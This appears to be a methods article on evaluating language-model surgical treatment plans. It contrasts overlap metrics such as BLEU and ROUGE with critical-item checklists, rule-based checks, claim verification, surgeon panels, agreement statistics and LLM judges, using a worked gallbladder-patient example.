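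In another test, radiologists edited the model's drafts instead of writing their own reports. The novices' BLEU-4 scores more than doubled and they omitted less, but they made more incorrect statements in some specialties and fewer in others. A rise in BLEU was therefore a fair sign of completeness in this test but a poor sign of accuracy.

Even the completeness that raises these scores may not be useful. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) examined the facts that a model's summary shared with a physician's, separating those with identifiable support in the record given to the model from those without. For a general-purpose model, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with sharing the unsupported facts but only at 0.10 with sharing the supported ones. For BLEU-4, the figures were 0.43 and 0.04. Most facts in the physicians' summaries had no identified support, perhaps because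 the physicians knew things that weren't in the record. A model can match such facts only by guessing or by using common phrases, and a surgical plan shouldn't rely on either.

### No direct test on surgical plans

A search of PubMed and a preprint server found no study that correlates BLEU or ROUGE with surgeons' ratings of individual surgical treatment plans. The two closest studies used other surgical texts.

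*Distilling Expert Surgical Knowledge* (2025) is about models that explain the anatomy visible during colon cancer surgery. It uses BLEU-4 and BERTScore alongside a surgical expert's ratings for 40 image-and-question pairs. Accuracy makes up 75% of the expert's rating and conciseness the other 25%. Explanations of anatomy are more predictable in content than treatment plans, so even a strong correlation between the metrics and the expert's ratings wouldn't carry over to treatment plans.

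*Keyword-augmented and semi-automatic generation of FESS reports* is about written records of completed sinus operations. Further training significantly raised BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR on 48 reports. Physicians compared the generated reports, after correction, with conventional ones. A third agreed that the content was similar and half were undecided, but most expected the tool to reduce their workload. The survey didn't cover the reports from before the training, so it can't show whether physicians saw an improvement that matched the higher scores.

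An evaluator who wants to rely on an overlap score for surgical plans must therefore validate it first. Based on the studies above, the validation needs at least two plans for every patient, surgeons who rate safety without knowing the source of each plan, and a correlation calculated within patients. A paired test on the same references takes little extra work, because it only requires editing the plans.

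### What the scores are good for

Some researchers defend overlap scores for clinical text in general. *MEDEC* (2024), a test of whether models can correct errors in clinical notes, uses ROUGE-1 and BERTScore because an earlier study found that they correlate highly with human judgement. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* argues that clinicians usually write drugs, findings and diagnoses in exact terms, so ROUGE-1 is a practical estimate of how much of the reference a note recovers.

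This argument partly holds for omissions, since a plan that never mentions apixaban can't match the word, but it doesn't hold for what the plan says about the drug. *MEDEC*'s task also favours ROUGE more than a full plan would, because the model corrects a single sentence, and one wrong drug name lowers the score far more in a sentence than in a long plan.

The stronger argument for overlap scores is that they can help detect a broken model, whether or not they agree with clinicians. They take very little computation, and a sudden change in them shows that the text has changed. In the spine MRI study by Palau and colleagues, near-zero BLEU scores revealed models whose output had collapsed into meaningless fragments. One of these models had a BERTScore as low as 22 out of 100, while most models scored above 85.

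This check can miss a badly wrong model, because fluent text about the wrong organ still shares some phrases with the reference. MAIRA-2's sample report on a spine scan begins by describing clear lungs, yet the model's BLEU on one set of scans was 0.92 out of 100, slightly above ChatGPT-5's 0.89.

Changes in output format are easier to catch. If a software update introduced a length limit that cut candidate C off after "general anaesthesia", the candidate's BLEU-4 would fall from 0.86 to 0.10. A new heading, a switch to bullet points or a reply in another language would also lower the score, and someone who opened a few of the plans would see the cause at once.

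Overlap scores can also help developers compare versions of one system, which is close to BLEU's original purpose. Callison-Burch and colleagues, who criticised BLEU in 2006, still considered it appropriate for tracking broad changes to a single system. Comparing versions is fairer than comparing different models, because style and length usually change less between versions. The patients, references and software settings have to stay the same.

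Scoring each new plan against the previous version's plan for the same patient also helps. The lowest scores show where the update changed the text most, so a surgeon can read those plans first. A low score doesn't mean that the new plan is worse. Training by Dou and colleagues, for example, lowered ROUGE-L but improved diagnosis. High-scoring plans still need to be read, because a plan in which the update reversed only one instruction would score high and be among the last the surgeon reads.

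## Checking each treatment decision against the patient and the guideline

A surgeon reading a plan for the gallbladder patient checks that it handles the operation, the allergy and the anticoagulant safely. An evaluator can do the same by splitting each candidate plan into decisions and marking each decision separately. Wording then affects the marks only if it changes what the surgical team would do.

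### Marking the three candidates

| Critical item | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names laparoscopic cholecystectomy | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tells the team not to give cefazolin | Fail: orders it | Pass | Pass |
| Has the patient omit three or four doses of apixaban | Pass | Pass | Fail: starts it |
| Whole plan | Fail | Pass | Fail |

A plan fails if it fails any critical item. Plan B therefore passes and plans A and C fail, although B had the lowest overlap scores.

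Without that rule, A and C would each get two marks out of three. On a 20-item checklist, a plan whose only error was fatal would score 95%. Averaging hides such an error, much as ROUGE does when the text is long.

The rule also makes pass rates fall as the list of critical items grows. If a model gets each item right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, 95% of its plans pass with one critical item but only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) pass with ten. Pass rates from two evaluations are therefore comparable only if both used the same items.

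The wording of an item determines how to score a plan that doesn't mention the subject. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) uses a language model to mark medical answers against guidelines. Under its instructions, an answer meets a recommendation against an action if it doesn't advise that action. This is reasonable for actions nobody would take unprompted, but anaesthetists give cefazolin routinely, so a plan that doesn't mention it leaves the gallbladder patient at some risk. The item in the table therefore requires an explicit warning, and the evaluator should record whether a failing plan omitted the warning or advised giving cefazolin.

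Some items need to state a condition. The apixaban item, omitting three doses, applies only to general anaesthesia, because the patient should omit five doses before a spinal. Once the item includes this condition, the candidate "use spinal anaesthesia and omit three doses of apixaban" fails, although it got the maximum BLEU score against two references.

### Matching treatments instead of words

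Critical items don't cover the other treatments in a plan, some of which may be useful and some harmful. Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, developed a way to mark these for breast cancer team meetings. A hospital team in Hull recorded two simulated meetings, which covered six cases. Two models then recommended treatments from the case descriptions and passages of the UK's NICE guidelines. One was MedGemma, which ran on a single local device, and the other was ChatGPT-5.2. Clinical experts listed the treatments in the team's plan and in each model's answer, then asked four questions:

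1. Does the model's treatment match one in the team's plan?
2. If not, is it a real treatment or an invented one?
3. If it doesn't match, could it still be appropriate for this patient?
4. Did the model miss any of the team's treatments, and if so, which?

The answers give several rates:

> precision = matching treatments ÷ all treatments the model proposed
>
> recall = matching treatments ÷ all treatments in the team's plan
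>
> Jaccard coefficient = matching treatments ÷ all different treatments in either list
>
> overgeneration = non-matching treatments ÷ all treatments the model proposed
>
> hallucination rate = invented treatments ÷ all treatments the model proposed
>
> miss rate = missed treatments ÷ all treatments in the team's plan

The team used one prompt to ask the model for a treatment plan directly, and another to ask it to work through the reasons for the decision first. The last column gives the share of non-matching treatments that the experts considered appropriate.

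| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | Miss rate | Invented | Extras judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, direct | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, direct | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| MedGemma, reasons first | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, reasons first | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

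The third question affects the result most. With the direct prompt, only 27% of MedGemma's treatments matched the team's plan, but the experts considered 78% of the others appropriate, so about 84% were acceptable overall. A comparison with the team's plan alone would have counted most of these as errors.

By the formulas, recall and miss rate should add up to 1, but in the table their sum ranges from 0.66 to 0.89. The experts may have accepted looser matches when looking for missed treatments than when matching treatments one by one. Anyone who adopts the four questions should define what counts as a match before marking starts.

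The study's best-known result comes from a separate exercise, in which the models labelled 66 possible interventions for each of the six cases as "yes", "no" or "not enough information". Two oncology experts agreed on the correct labels. MedGemma correctly labelled 14 of the 44 "yes" interventions, a recall of 0.318, and ChatGPT-5.2 correctly labelled 6, a recall of 0.136.

The difference was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.041 to 0.327), but the calculation treats all 396 labels as independent even though they come from only six patients. The result also depends on how the evaluator scores "not enough information". If it counts as "yes", recall is 0.83 for MedGemma and 0.91 for ChatGPT-5.2. ChatGPT-5.2 also had higher recall in the free-text answers, so the study doesn't establish which model is better at finding the right treatments.

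Accuracy is even less useful here. MedGemma labelled 83.6% of the interventions correctly and ChatGPT-5.2 labelled 80.8%, with uncertain answers counted as "no". Answering "no" to everything would have scored 88.9%, because most of the listed interventions are wrong for any one patient.

A fixed list saves time, because the experts only had to label each of the six cases once instead of reading 24 free-text answers. But the list mixes operations with scans, laboratory tests and staging terms, and all 66 entries count equally. Dhiman and colleagues note that missing chemotherapy is unlikely to have the same consequences as missing an armpit biopsy. The list also has an entry for "mastectomy" but not for which breast, so a plan for the wrong side could get full marks.

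Drug names cause a different matching problem. "CapeOx" is a combination of capecitabine and oxaliplatin. If a candidate contains "CapeOx" and the reference spells out the two drugs, no n-gram in the name matches, although the treatment is identical. Lyu and colleagues dealt with this when training GatorOnco, the colorectal cancer system that oncologists rated about as safe as their colleagues' plans. They converted each regimen into a set of drugs and compared the sets by the Dice coefficient:

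> Dice = 2 × shared drugs ÷ (drugs in the candidate + drugs in the reference)
>
> reward = 1 + 0.5 × Dice if the type of treatment is right; otherwise 0

"CapeOx" then has a Dice score of 1 against its two component drugs, and the reward is 1.5. If the candidate names two of three drugs and adds no others, the Dice score is 4/5 and the reward is 1.4. A plan for radiotherapy when the oncologists chose chemotherapy gets a reward of 0, whatever drugs it mentions.

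The team used this formula to train the model but not to evaluate the final plans. It would be too generous for evaluation, because a plan with the right type of treatment but every drug wrong still gets 1 out of 1.5. It also doesn't distinguish giving a drug from withholding it. Candidate A and the gallbladder reference both mention cefazolin and apixaban, so their Dice is 1 even though A orders the drug that the reference forbids.

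Comparing instructions instead of drug names would fix this. The reference then contains "avoid cefazolin" and "stop apixaban", while A contains "give cefazolin" and "stop apixaban". One of the two instructions matches, so A's Dice is 0.5, as is C's. B's is 1 if the program counts "contraindicated" as "avoid" and "hold" as "stop".

### Rules for content and order

A set of treatments has no order, so matching sets can't show whether a plan lists the right treatments in the wrong order. In the gastric bypass study, Li and colleagues checked order with explicit rules, which two experienced surgeons wrote from the protocol that researchers had used to label 140 recorded operations. The surgeons included only requirements already implicit in the protocol and left out disputed preferences. The table shows the four kinds of rule for the leak test, with equivalents for the gallbladder patient.

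| Kind of rule | Leak test in a gastric bypass | Gallbladder patient |
|---|---|---|
| Required steps | Place the tube, clamp the bowel, inject dye, look for leaks | Name the operation, warn against cefazolin, stop apixaban |
| Allowed steps | Place a retractor, control bleeding, wash out the area | Give paracetamol for pain |
| Dependencies | Clamp before injecting dye; look for leaks afterwards | If the anaesthetic is spinal, omit five doses of apixaban |
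| Prohibited orders | Don't control bleeding or wash out before clamping; don't repeat core test steps after the last inspection | Don't restart apixaban before the operation |

A sequence is valid if it satisfies every rule for its phase of the operation. The team built 191 valid sequences, many of which differ from the standard sequence, and 199 invalid ones. The published percentages correspond to 71 invalid sequences with only order errors, 68 with only content errors and 60 with both.

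Li and colleagues used these sequences to test three measures that compare a list of steps with the standard list. Unlike BLEU and ROUGE, these measures compare step labels rather than the wording of a plan. Normalised edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, relative to length. The Jaccard index is the number of steps the lists share, divided by the total number of distinct steps across both. Relative order accuracy measures how often pairs of steps come in the same order in both lists. The team took a similarity of at least 0.7 to mean that the sequence was valid.

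These measures can give the wrong result for the leak test. Suppose the surgeon places the tube, clamps the bowel, controls some bleeding, washes out the area, injects the dye and looks for leaks. This follows all the rules, but the two extra steps lower the edit similarity to 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, so the sequence fails. Suppose instead that the surgeon performs only the four required steps but injects the dye before clamping the bowel, which ruins the test. Five of the six pairs of steps are still in the right order, so relative order accuracy is 0.83 and the sequence passes.

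The team also asked six language models to judge each sequence. The table shows the percentage of valid sequences each method accepted and the percentage of invalid ones it rejected.

| Method | Valid accepted | Order errors rejected | Content errors rejected | Both errors rejected | All invalid rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 18.8 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| Jaccard index | 40.3 | 46.5 | 85.3 | 85.0 | 71.4 |
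| Relative order accuracy | 93.2 | 11.3 | 17.6 | 20.0 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.5 | 11.3 | 85.3 | 98.3 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.4 | 18.3 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 69.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8 | 80.3 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Hulu-Med 32B | 99.0 | 8.5 | 58.8 | 75.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2 | 35.2 | 85.3 | 95.0 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.8 | 38.0 | 91.2 | 93.3 | 72.9 |

At a cut-off of 0.7, edit distance rejected most invalid sequences, but only because it rejected nearly every sequence, while relative order accuracy accepted nearly every sequence. For all three similarity measures, the average of the "valid accepted" and "all invalid rejected" columns is between 54 and 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. A different cut-off would change these figures.

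The language models did better overall, with averages of 72 to 84%, and most were good at spotting missing or misplaced content. But five of the six rejected fewer than 40% of the sequences whose only error was the order of the steps. ChatGPT approved a leak test with the dye injected before clamping because all the required steps were present. Claude caught most order errors but also rejected 38% of the valid sequences.

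The judges' instructions probably explain part of this. Li and colleagues withheld the order rules because a judge that had them would only be applying the answer key. They also told the judges to reject a sequence for its order only if that order made the phase's goal impossible. The study therefore didn't test how well a language model applies order rules when it has them. Newer models have also since replaced the ones tested.

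*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares letting a language model apply a guideline with having a program apply it. In its system, MedDEx, a language model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed set of facts. An ordinary program then follows the guideline's decision tree, so the same facts always lead to the same decision. On one benchmark, MedDEx reached the guideline's conclusion in 96% of cases with the small model Qwen3-8B, compared with 84% for the best method that gave the same model the guideline and let it decide. On another benchmark, the difference was under half a percentage point, because the guideline often left several options open and the language model had to choose among them. Evaluators can also have a language model or a person find the facts and a program apply the rules.

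Li and colleagues also used their rules to check sequences generated by ten video models. Given only a video clip, the phase and the steps already completed, the best model, Lingshu-32B, recognised the current step in 39.4% of clips. It completed the current phase without breaking a rule in 31.1% of cases and planned the next phase correctly in 46.5%. When it was also given the current step, it completed the current phase correctly in 51.1% of cases.

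Giving the models a list of the steps that belong to each phase helped much more. Lingshu-7B's success in planning the next phase rose from 4.5% to 62.6%. With written descriptions of the steps instead of the list, it was 0.9%. With both, the best model reached 89.2%. But the list is also one of the four kinds of rule used for marking, so some of this gain comes from showing the models part of what they are marked on.

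### Checking claims one at a time

Writing rules for every operation takes a lot of surgeons' time. An older and more general approach is to split the reference into short factual claims and check each one. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DocLens*, did this for clinical notes, radiology summaries and patients' questions, using GPT-4 to split the texts and do most of the checking:

> claim recall = reference claims that the candidate supports ÷ all reference claims
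>
> claim precision = candidate claims that the reference supports ÷ all candidate claims

The gallbladder reference contains four instructions: the operation, the anaesthetic, the warning about cefazolin and the timing of apixaban. B supports all four, while A and C support three each, so claim recall ranks B, the safe plan, first. But if the program that splits the reference into claims lists the previous anaphylaxis as a fifth, A falls from 3/4 to 3/5 and C rises to 4/5, although neither plan has changed. All claims count equally unless someone marks the critical ones.

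Xie and colleagues compared claim recall with medical experts' judgements of completeness. For the assessment and plan section of the note, claim recall had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with those judgements, while ROUGE-L recall had a correlation of −0.39.

These figures exaggerate the difference between the two measures in ordinary use. The measures agreed on most pairs of notes, but to save the experts' time, the team showed them only pairs that the measures ranked in opposite orders. The experts also received the list of reference claims and estimated what percentage of them each note supported, so the correlation mainly shows that GPT-4 counted claims much as the experts did. In a separate comparison, the experts' overall preferences also agreed better with claim recall than with ROUGE-L.

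Weaker checkers made mistakes that would matter in a surgical plan. Mistral, a small open model, accepted "systolic ejection murmur" as full support for a claim that the murmur was unchanged. It also accepted "no tenderness" as evidence that the abdomen had no masses. Similarly, it might accept "stop apixaban" as support for "stop apixaban 48 hours before surgery", although the timing is critical.

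Xie and colleagues also asked the note-writing models to cite the lines of the doctor–patient conversation behind each statement, then checked whether those lines supported it. This check doesn't require a reference text. For a surgical plan, the model could cite the patient's record instead, and it would have no line to cite for an unsupported addition such as "continue insulin."

### Checking whether one statement follows from another

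Logical verification goes a step further by testing whether a conclusion must follow from the stated facts. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, applied it to chest X-ray reports, which usually list the findings first and then give an impression, or diagnosis. Their check has three steps:

1. A language model turns the findings into a list of true and false statements, such as whether the angle between the diaphragm and the ribs looks blunted.
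2. A set of rules links findings to diagnoses. GPT-5.2 drafted the rules from clinical guidelines, and clinicians corrected them.
3. A program called a solver assumes that the diagnosis is false and looks for any way to make this consistent with the findings and the rules. If there is none, the diagnosis must follow.

Each diagnosis then falls into one of four groups: in the impression and supported by the findings, in the impression but unsupported, missing from the impression although the findings require it, or correctly excluded.

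The gallbladder patient's record lists "previous anaphylaxis to cefazolin", and the rule is "if a patient has had anaphylaxis to a drug, do not give it". Candidate A's "give cefazolin" contradicts them, and the solver would detect this without a reference plan. But the facts have to come from the patient's record. Singh and colleagues took them from the findings in the model's own report, so a model that missed something on the X-ray could still pass. Similarly, a surgical plan that left the allergy out of its patient summary would be internally consistent but still dangerous.

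Singh and colleagues first scored seven models' reports with overlap measures. BLEU for whole reports ranged from 0.002 to 0.021 and ROUGE-L from 0.04 to 0.17. They attribute the low scores to paraphrasing, but they didn't separate its effect from that of wrong content, which would also lower the scores. Qwen3-VL-8B had the lowest BLEU and ROUGE-L for whole reports but the highest precision in the logical check, where 94% of its diagnoses followed from its findings. However, it stated only 43% of the diagnoses that its findings required.

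The paper also reports much higher scores, which it calls "soundness" and "completeness". Its formulas imply that soundness should equal precision and completeness should equal recall, but the results table lists a soundness of 0.96 and a precision of 0.53 for Lingshu-7B. The higher scores may count the many diagnoses that the models correctly left out, so precision and recall are safer to use.

Singh and colleagues then removed every unsupported diagnosis from the reports and compared the rest with the known diagnoses in two sets of X-rays. Precision rose for every model, by 0.2 to 18 percentage points, and recall fell by 1 to 9 points. Some of the removed diagnoses were therefore correct, even though the model had not listed the findings to justify them.

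### Who writes the items, and from what

Item-by-item checks depend on the list of items just as overlap scores depend on the reference. If the surgeon who writes the list for the gallbladder patient overlooks the allergy, the list will cover only the operation and apixaban, and candidate A will pass.

Working from the record instead of the reference plan makes this less likely. The writer can create an item for every recorded allergy, regular drug and abnormal result that affects treatment. A second clinician should do the same independently, before either has seen a candidate plan, and the two should then settle any differences. The experts in Dhiman and colleagues' study set their labels this way. A language model can produce a first draft, as in the studies by Singh and Lu, but clinicians still have to check it against the record and the guideline.

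The list can't cover everything a model might add. In the breast cancer study, 56 to 73% of the models' proposed treatments were not in the team's plan. Someone therefore has to read each candidate for instructions that aren't on the list and ask Dhiman and colleagues' third question about each instruction. A plan should fail if it contains an extra instruction that could seriously harm the patient.

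### When guidelines conflict or the record is incomplete

A guideline may allow several treatments, and two guidelines may conflict. When more than one option is valid, Lu and colleagues' program returns all the permitted decisions. Evaluators can do the same, but they should group decisions that depend on each other, such as the type of anaesthetic and the number of apixaban doses to omit.

If one guideline requires what another forbids, the panel should decide which one applies at that hospital before any scoring. If it can't decide, the item shouldn't be marked critical, because a plan would then fail for taking one side of an open clinical question. The list also needs a date, as a reference plan does, because guidelines change often. Lyu and colleagues report that the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines many US oncologists follow, made 241 updates to 88 guidelines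 in 2024.

Evaluators need a separate answer for missing information. Singh and colleagues treated any finding that a report didn't mention as absent, which matches how radiologists usually write. That assumption is unsafe for a surgical record, where a blank allergy field may only mean that nobody asked. Suppose the gallbladder patient's record lacked a kidney function test. Apixaban leaves the body more slowly when the kidneys work poorly, so the best plan would be to get the test before setting the last dose. This plan would wrongly fail an item that required a fixed number of doses.

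If "not enough information" is an allowed answer, a model can overuse it. In the breast cancer study, the experts chose that label for nine of the 396 interventions, while each model chose it roughly 150 times. An evaluator should accept it only where the clinicians who wrote the items agreed that the record was insufficient.

### How extraction errors enter

A program that applies the rules perfectly still gives the wrong answer if it starts from the wrong facts. Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx on 1,000 lung cancer cases, in Chinese and English, with three small models. When MedDEx had to work out the cancer stage from the record, it got the exact stage right in only 18 to 32% of cases. Its agreement with the reference treatment plans was 7 to 11 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than when it was given the correct stage. Larger models would probably read the records better, but any remaining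 errors would affect the decision in the same way.

A program can also make errors when it reads the candidate plan. Singh and colleagues had experts inspect 100 of their translations from text to logical statements. The experts found no mistakes, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long list. If a checker marks each of ten critical items correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it will wrongly fail about 18% of safe plans. A clinician should therefore review every failed plan before the evaluator reports it as unsafe. Wrong passes are more dangerous and harder to notice, so the clinician should also review a random sample of the plans that passed.

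### Why passing every rule is not enough

Li and colleagues call their rules a "safety floor". A sequence that satisfies them avoids the errors the surgeons wrote down, but it may still be slow, repetitive or worse than another valid sequence.

Candidate B has the same limitation. It passes all three critical items but doesn't specify a replacement antibiotic or when to restart apixaban. A fuller plan that restarted apixaban the day after surgery would also pass, and so would one that restarted it three weeks later and left the patient without protection against stroke. The evaluator could add an item for the restart date, but the same problem would come up with pain relief, follow-up and the choice between two acceptable operations. Some of these decisions require weighing competing risks for a particular patient, and a pass or fail can't record how well a plan balances them.

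## Grading by surgeons and by language models

A surgeon who reads a whole plan can judge how well it balances competing risks, but surgeons' time is expensive, so many researchers now use language models to grade plans. Both kinds of grader need written criteria, and someone has to check their grades.

### Running a panel

The panel should consist of clinicians who make these decisions in their own work. For the gallbladder patient, it should include surgeons who regularly remove gallbladders and at least one anaesthetist, because the antibiotic and the timing of apixaban concern both specialties. An evaluator should report each grader's specialty, hospital and years of experience, since a grader described as "senior" can have as little as three years of experience.

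Graders need the full patient record. Candidate A includes cefazolin, which looks like routine care to a grader who doesn't know about the patient's allergy. Graders shouldn't see the reference plan until they have finished, or they may score the candidate on how closely it matches the reference.

Graders also shouldn't know who wrote each plan. The evaluator can put all the plans in one layout, shuffle them and mix in some written by surgeons, much as GatorOnco's evaluators did with oncologists' plans. Graders may still recognize the author from the style. Asking them at the end to guess who wrote each plan shows how well the blinding worked.

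Each grader gives four marks. Correctness is whether the decisions are right for this patient, and safety is what could happen if the team followed the plan as written. Completeness is whether any needed decision is missing, and readability is how easily a colleague could use the plan. Every mark needs a written description, or one surgeon's 3 will be another's 4. A safety scale might look like this:

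| Mark | Description | Example for the gallbladder patient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safe to follow as written | Avoids cefazolin and gives correct dates for stopping and restarting apixaban |
| 3 | Has a gap that is unlikely to cause lasting harm | Also names no pain relief |
| 2 | Could cause serious harm if nobody notices the problem | Doesn't mention the allergy |
| 1 | Could cause death or lasting injury if followed | "Give cefazolin" |

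*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) describes a scale of this kind, with plain-language criteria and examples, for surgeons' comments to trainees during operations. Raters with clinical knowledge reached substantial agreement on five of its six criteria.

Graders should score alone first, then discuss the plans on which they differ. The evaluator should keep the marks from before and after the discussion. Discussion helps when one surgeon spotted something the others missed, but it can also lead junior graders to adopt a senior colleague's view.

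### Why safety needs its own mark

Averaging scores across criteria can rank a plan that could kill the patient above a safer one. Suppose the panel marks each plan from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, readability and safety. A polished, detailed version of candidate A gets 3, 4, 4 and 1, an average of 3. A terse plan with every drug instruction right gets 4, 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2.75.

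Averaging across graders causes the same problem. If two surgeons overlook the order for cefazolin and give 4 for safety, while a third notices it and gives 1, the mean is 3, the score for a harmless gap. The evaluator should report the number of plans that any grader marked 1 or 2, and the panel should discuss each one.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two surgeons judge 20 plans as safe or unsafe:

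| | Surgeon 2: safe | Surgeon 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon 1: safe | 14 | 2 |
| Surgeon 1: unsafe | 2 | 2 |

They agree on 16 of the 20 plans, or 80%. But each called 80% of the plans safe, so they would often agree by chance. The expected chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for "safe" plus 0.2 × 0.2 for "unsafe", or 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

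> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.375

That is much less impressive than 80%. At least one surgeon called six plans unsafe, and they agreed on only two of those.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from the disagreement between graders. It works with more than two graders, missing marks and ordered scales. On an ordered scale, it can treat marks of 1 and 4 as a larger disagreement than marks of 3 and 4.

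> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The surgeons disagreed on 20% of the plans. Two marks drawn at random from their 40 would differ 32.8% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.328, or 0.39.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between plans:

> ICC = variance between plans ÷ (variance between plans + variance from graders and chance)

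If these variances are 2 and 1, the ICC for one surgeon's marks is 2/3, or 0.67. Averaging three surgeons' marks divides the second variance by three, which raises the ICC to 0.86 even though no surgeon graded any better. A published ICC therefore needs to be labelled as describing either one grader or an average.

These statistics measure agreement among graders, not accuracy. If the evaluator gave every surgeon a record that omitted the allergy, they could all wrongly mark candidate A as safe and still agree perfectly. Low agreement doesn't prove that the graders are careless either, since competent surgeons differ on some treatment choices.

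### A joint verdict and three separate ones

Two surgical studies published in autumn 2026 used opposite panel designs. *Evaluation of DeepSeek with a RAG-based knowledge base in preoperative assessment* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested two DeepSeek models, Chat and the reasoning model R1, on the records of 292 patients scheduled for hip or knee replacement. Each model was tested with and without passages from 21 guidelines. Five orthopaedic surgeons discussed each assessment without knowing which model had written it, then gave it one joint set of marks for correctness, helpfulness, completeness and adaptability.

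The panel found the R1 versions more helpful and more complete. Correctness scores did not differ significantly, and the median was 3 out of 5 for all four versions. The article's text and table are inconsistent about whether the total score differed.

The panel did not mark the plans for safety, though another part of the study suggests it should have. The models also judged whether each patient was fit for surgery, and Wu and colleagues compared the answers with what had happened. R1 with guidelines, the most accurate version, judged 16 of the 35 patients who had not had surgery (45.7%) fit for it. Some of those operations may have been postponed for non-medical reasons, so not all 16 answers were necessarily wrong. But readers can't tell from the panel's marks which ones were dangerous.

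*PancreaGuide for Computed Tomography Report Interpretation and Perioperative Consultation in Pancreatic Cancer* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that supplies a general model with material from guidelines and research on pancreatic surgery. Three senior pancreatic surgeons independently graded answers to 62 standard questions, such as how to grade a leak from the pancreas after surgery. The answers came from three models, each with and without PancreaGuide, and the surgeons didn't know which system had produced each answer. They gave separate marks for safety, accuracy, completeness, consistency and robustness. Average overall scores ranged from 2.31 for DeepSeek alone to 3.88 for Gemini with PancreaGuide.

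The ICC for the average of three surgeons' grades was 0.850 (95% confidence interval 0.840 to 0.860). This corresponds to about 0.65 for a single surgeon by the formula above. The wide gap between the best and worst systems also raises the ICC, because graders agree more easily when the answers differ more in quality.

The surgeons graded general answers, so their grades couldn't show whether a model would overlook a particular patient's allergy. In a separate exercise, two senior surgeons reviewed 233 cases in which a model's reading of a real patient's scan report didn't match the treatment given, and chose the main reason for each mismatch. They agreed on 65.7% of the cases (kappa 0.580), and a third surgeon settled the rest.

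| | Joint replacement study | PancreaGuide |
|---|---|---|
| What the panel graded | Assessments of 292 real patients | Answers to 62 general questions |
| Marks | One joint verdict from five surgeons | Separate marks from three surgeons |
| Separate safety mark | No | Yes |
| Can show how far surgeons agree | No | Yes |
| Can show whether advice suits a patient | Yes | No |

A verdict that five surgeons reach together may be better than any one surgeon's opinion, because they pool what they noticed. But it doesn't show whether all five agreed from the start or three persuaded the other two. An evaluation of treatment plans should use real patients, as the joint replacement study did, and collect independent marks and a separate safety score, as PancreaGuide did.

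### Cost, small samples and fluent writing

Four models' assessments of 292 patients make 1,168 texts. If each of the five surgeons spent five minutes on every text, grading would take almost 490 hours in total. Having three readers grade each of PancreaGuide's 372 answers would take 93 hours at the same pace. Evaluators can save time by having two surgeons grade everything and a third read only the plans on which the first two disagree.

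Surgeons who grade only a few plans can miss rare dangers. If they find no unsafe plan among n plans, the true rate of unsafe plans could be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That is 10% for 30 plans and 1% for 300. Plans for the same patient tend to share the same difficulties, so ten plans for each of 30 patients provide less information than one plan for each of 300 patients.

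Graders may also reward good writing. In the lung surgery study described earlier, the panel rated a model's remark as better than the surgeon's, although the model's remark described a body mass index of 36 as low. The joint replacement panel may have preferred R1 for a similar reason, since R1 seemed more helpful but not more correct. But R1 also calculated a heart-risk score more accurately than Chat, so the preference may be deserved. Neither study tested this directly by varying a text's style while keeping its content the same.

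*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that plausible general advice can earn high marks. It tested GPT-5 on only the beginning of each case and graded the answers with the marking schemes from earlier physician-graded studies. On four of five questions about managing a patient, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the marks after seeing 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words. Ten tokens, which in one case ended partway through the word "cirrhosis", were enough for three of them.

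The questions revealed some of the missing detail, and the grader was a language model trained to imitate physicians' marks. Even so, the marking schemes gave little credit for attention to the individual patient. An evaluator can run the same test on surgical plans by generating some from a record with the allergies and drug list removed. If those plans get nearly the same marks as plans based on the full record, the panel or its criteria are overlooking the most important patient details.

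### How a language model grades

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It receives the candidate plan, the criteria and usually a reference plan, and returns marks with reasons. It also needs the patient's record, or it will miss any contraindication that the reference leaves out.

The judge may give one overall mark or answer a series of narrow questions. A narrow question such as "Does the plan tell the team not to give cefazolin?" leaves less room for interpretation than "How safe is this plan?" In *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of personal health assistants, splitting broad criteria into yes-or-no items raised the judge's ICC with six experts from 0.291 to 0.876.

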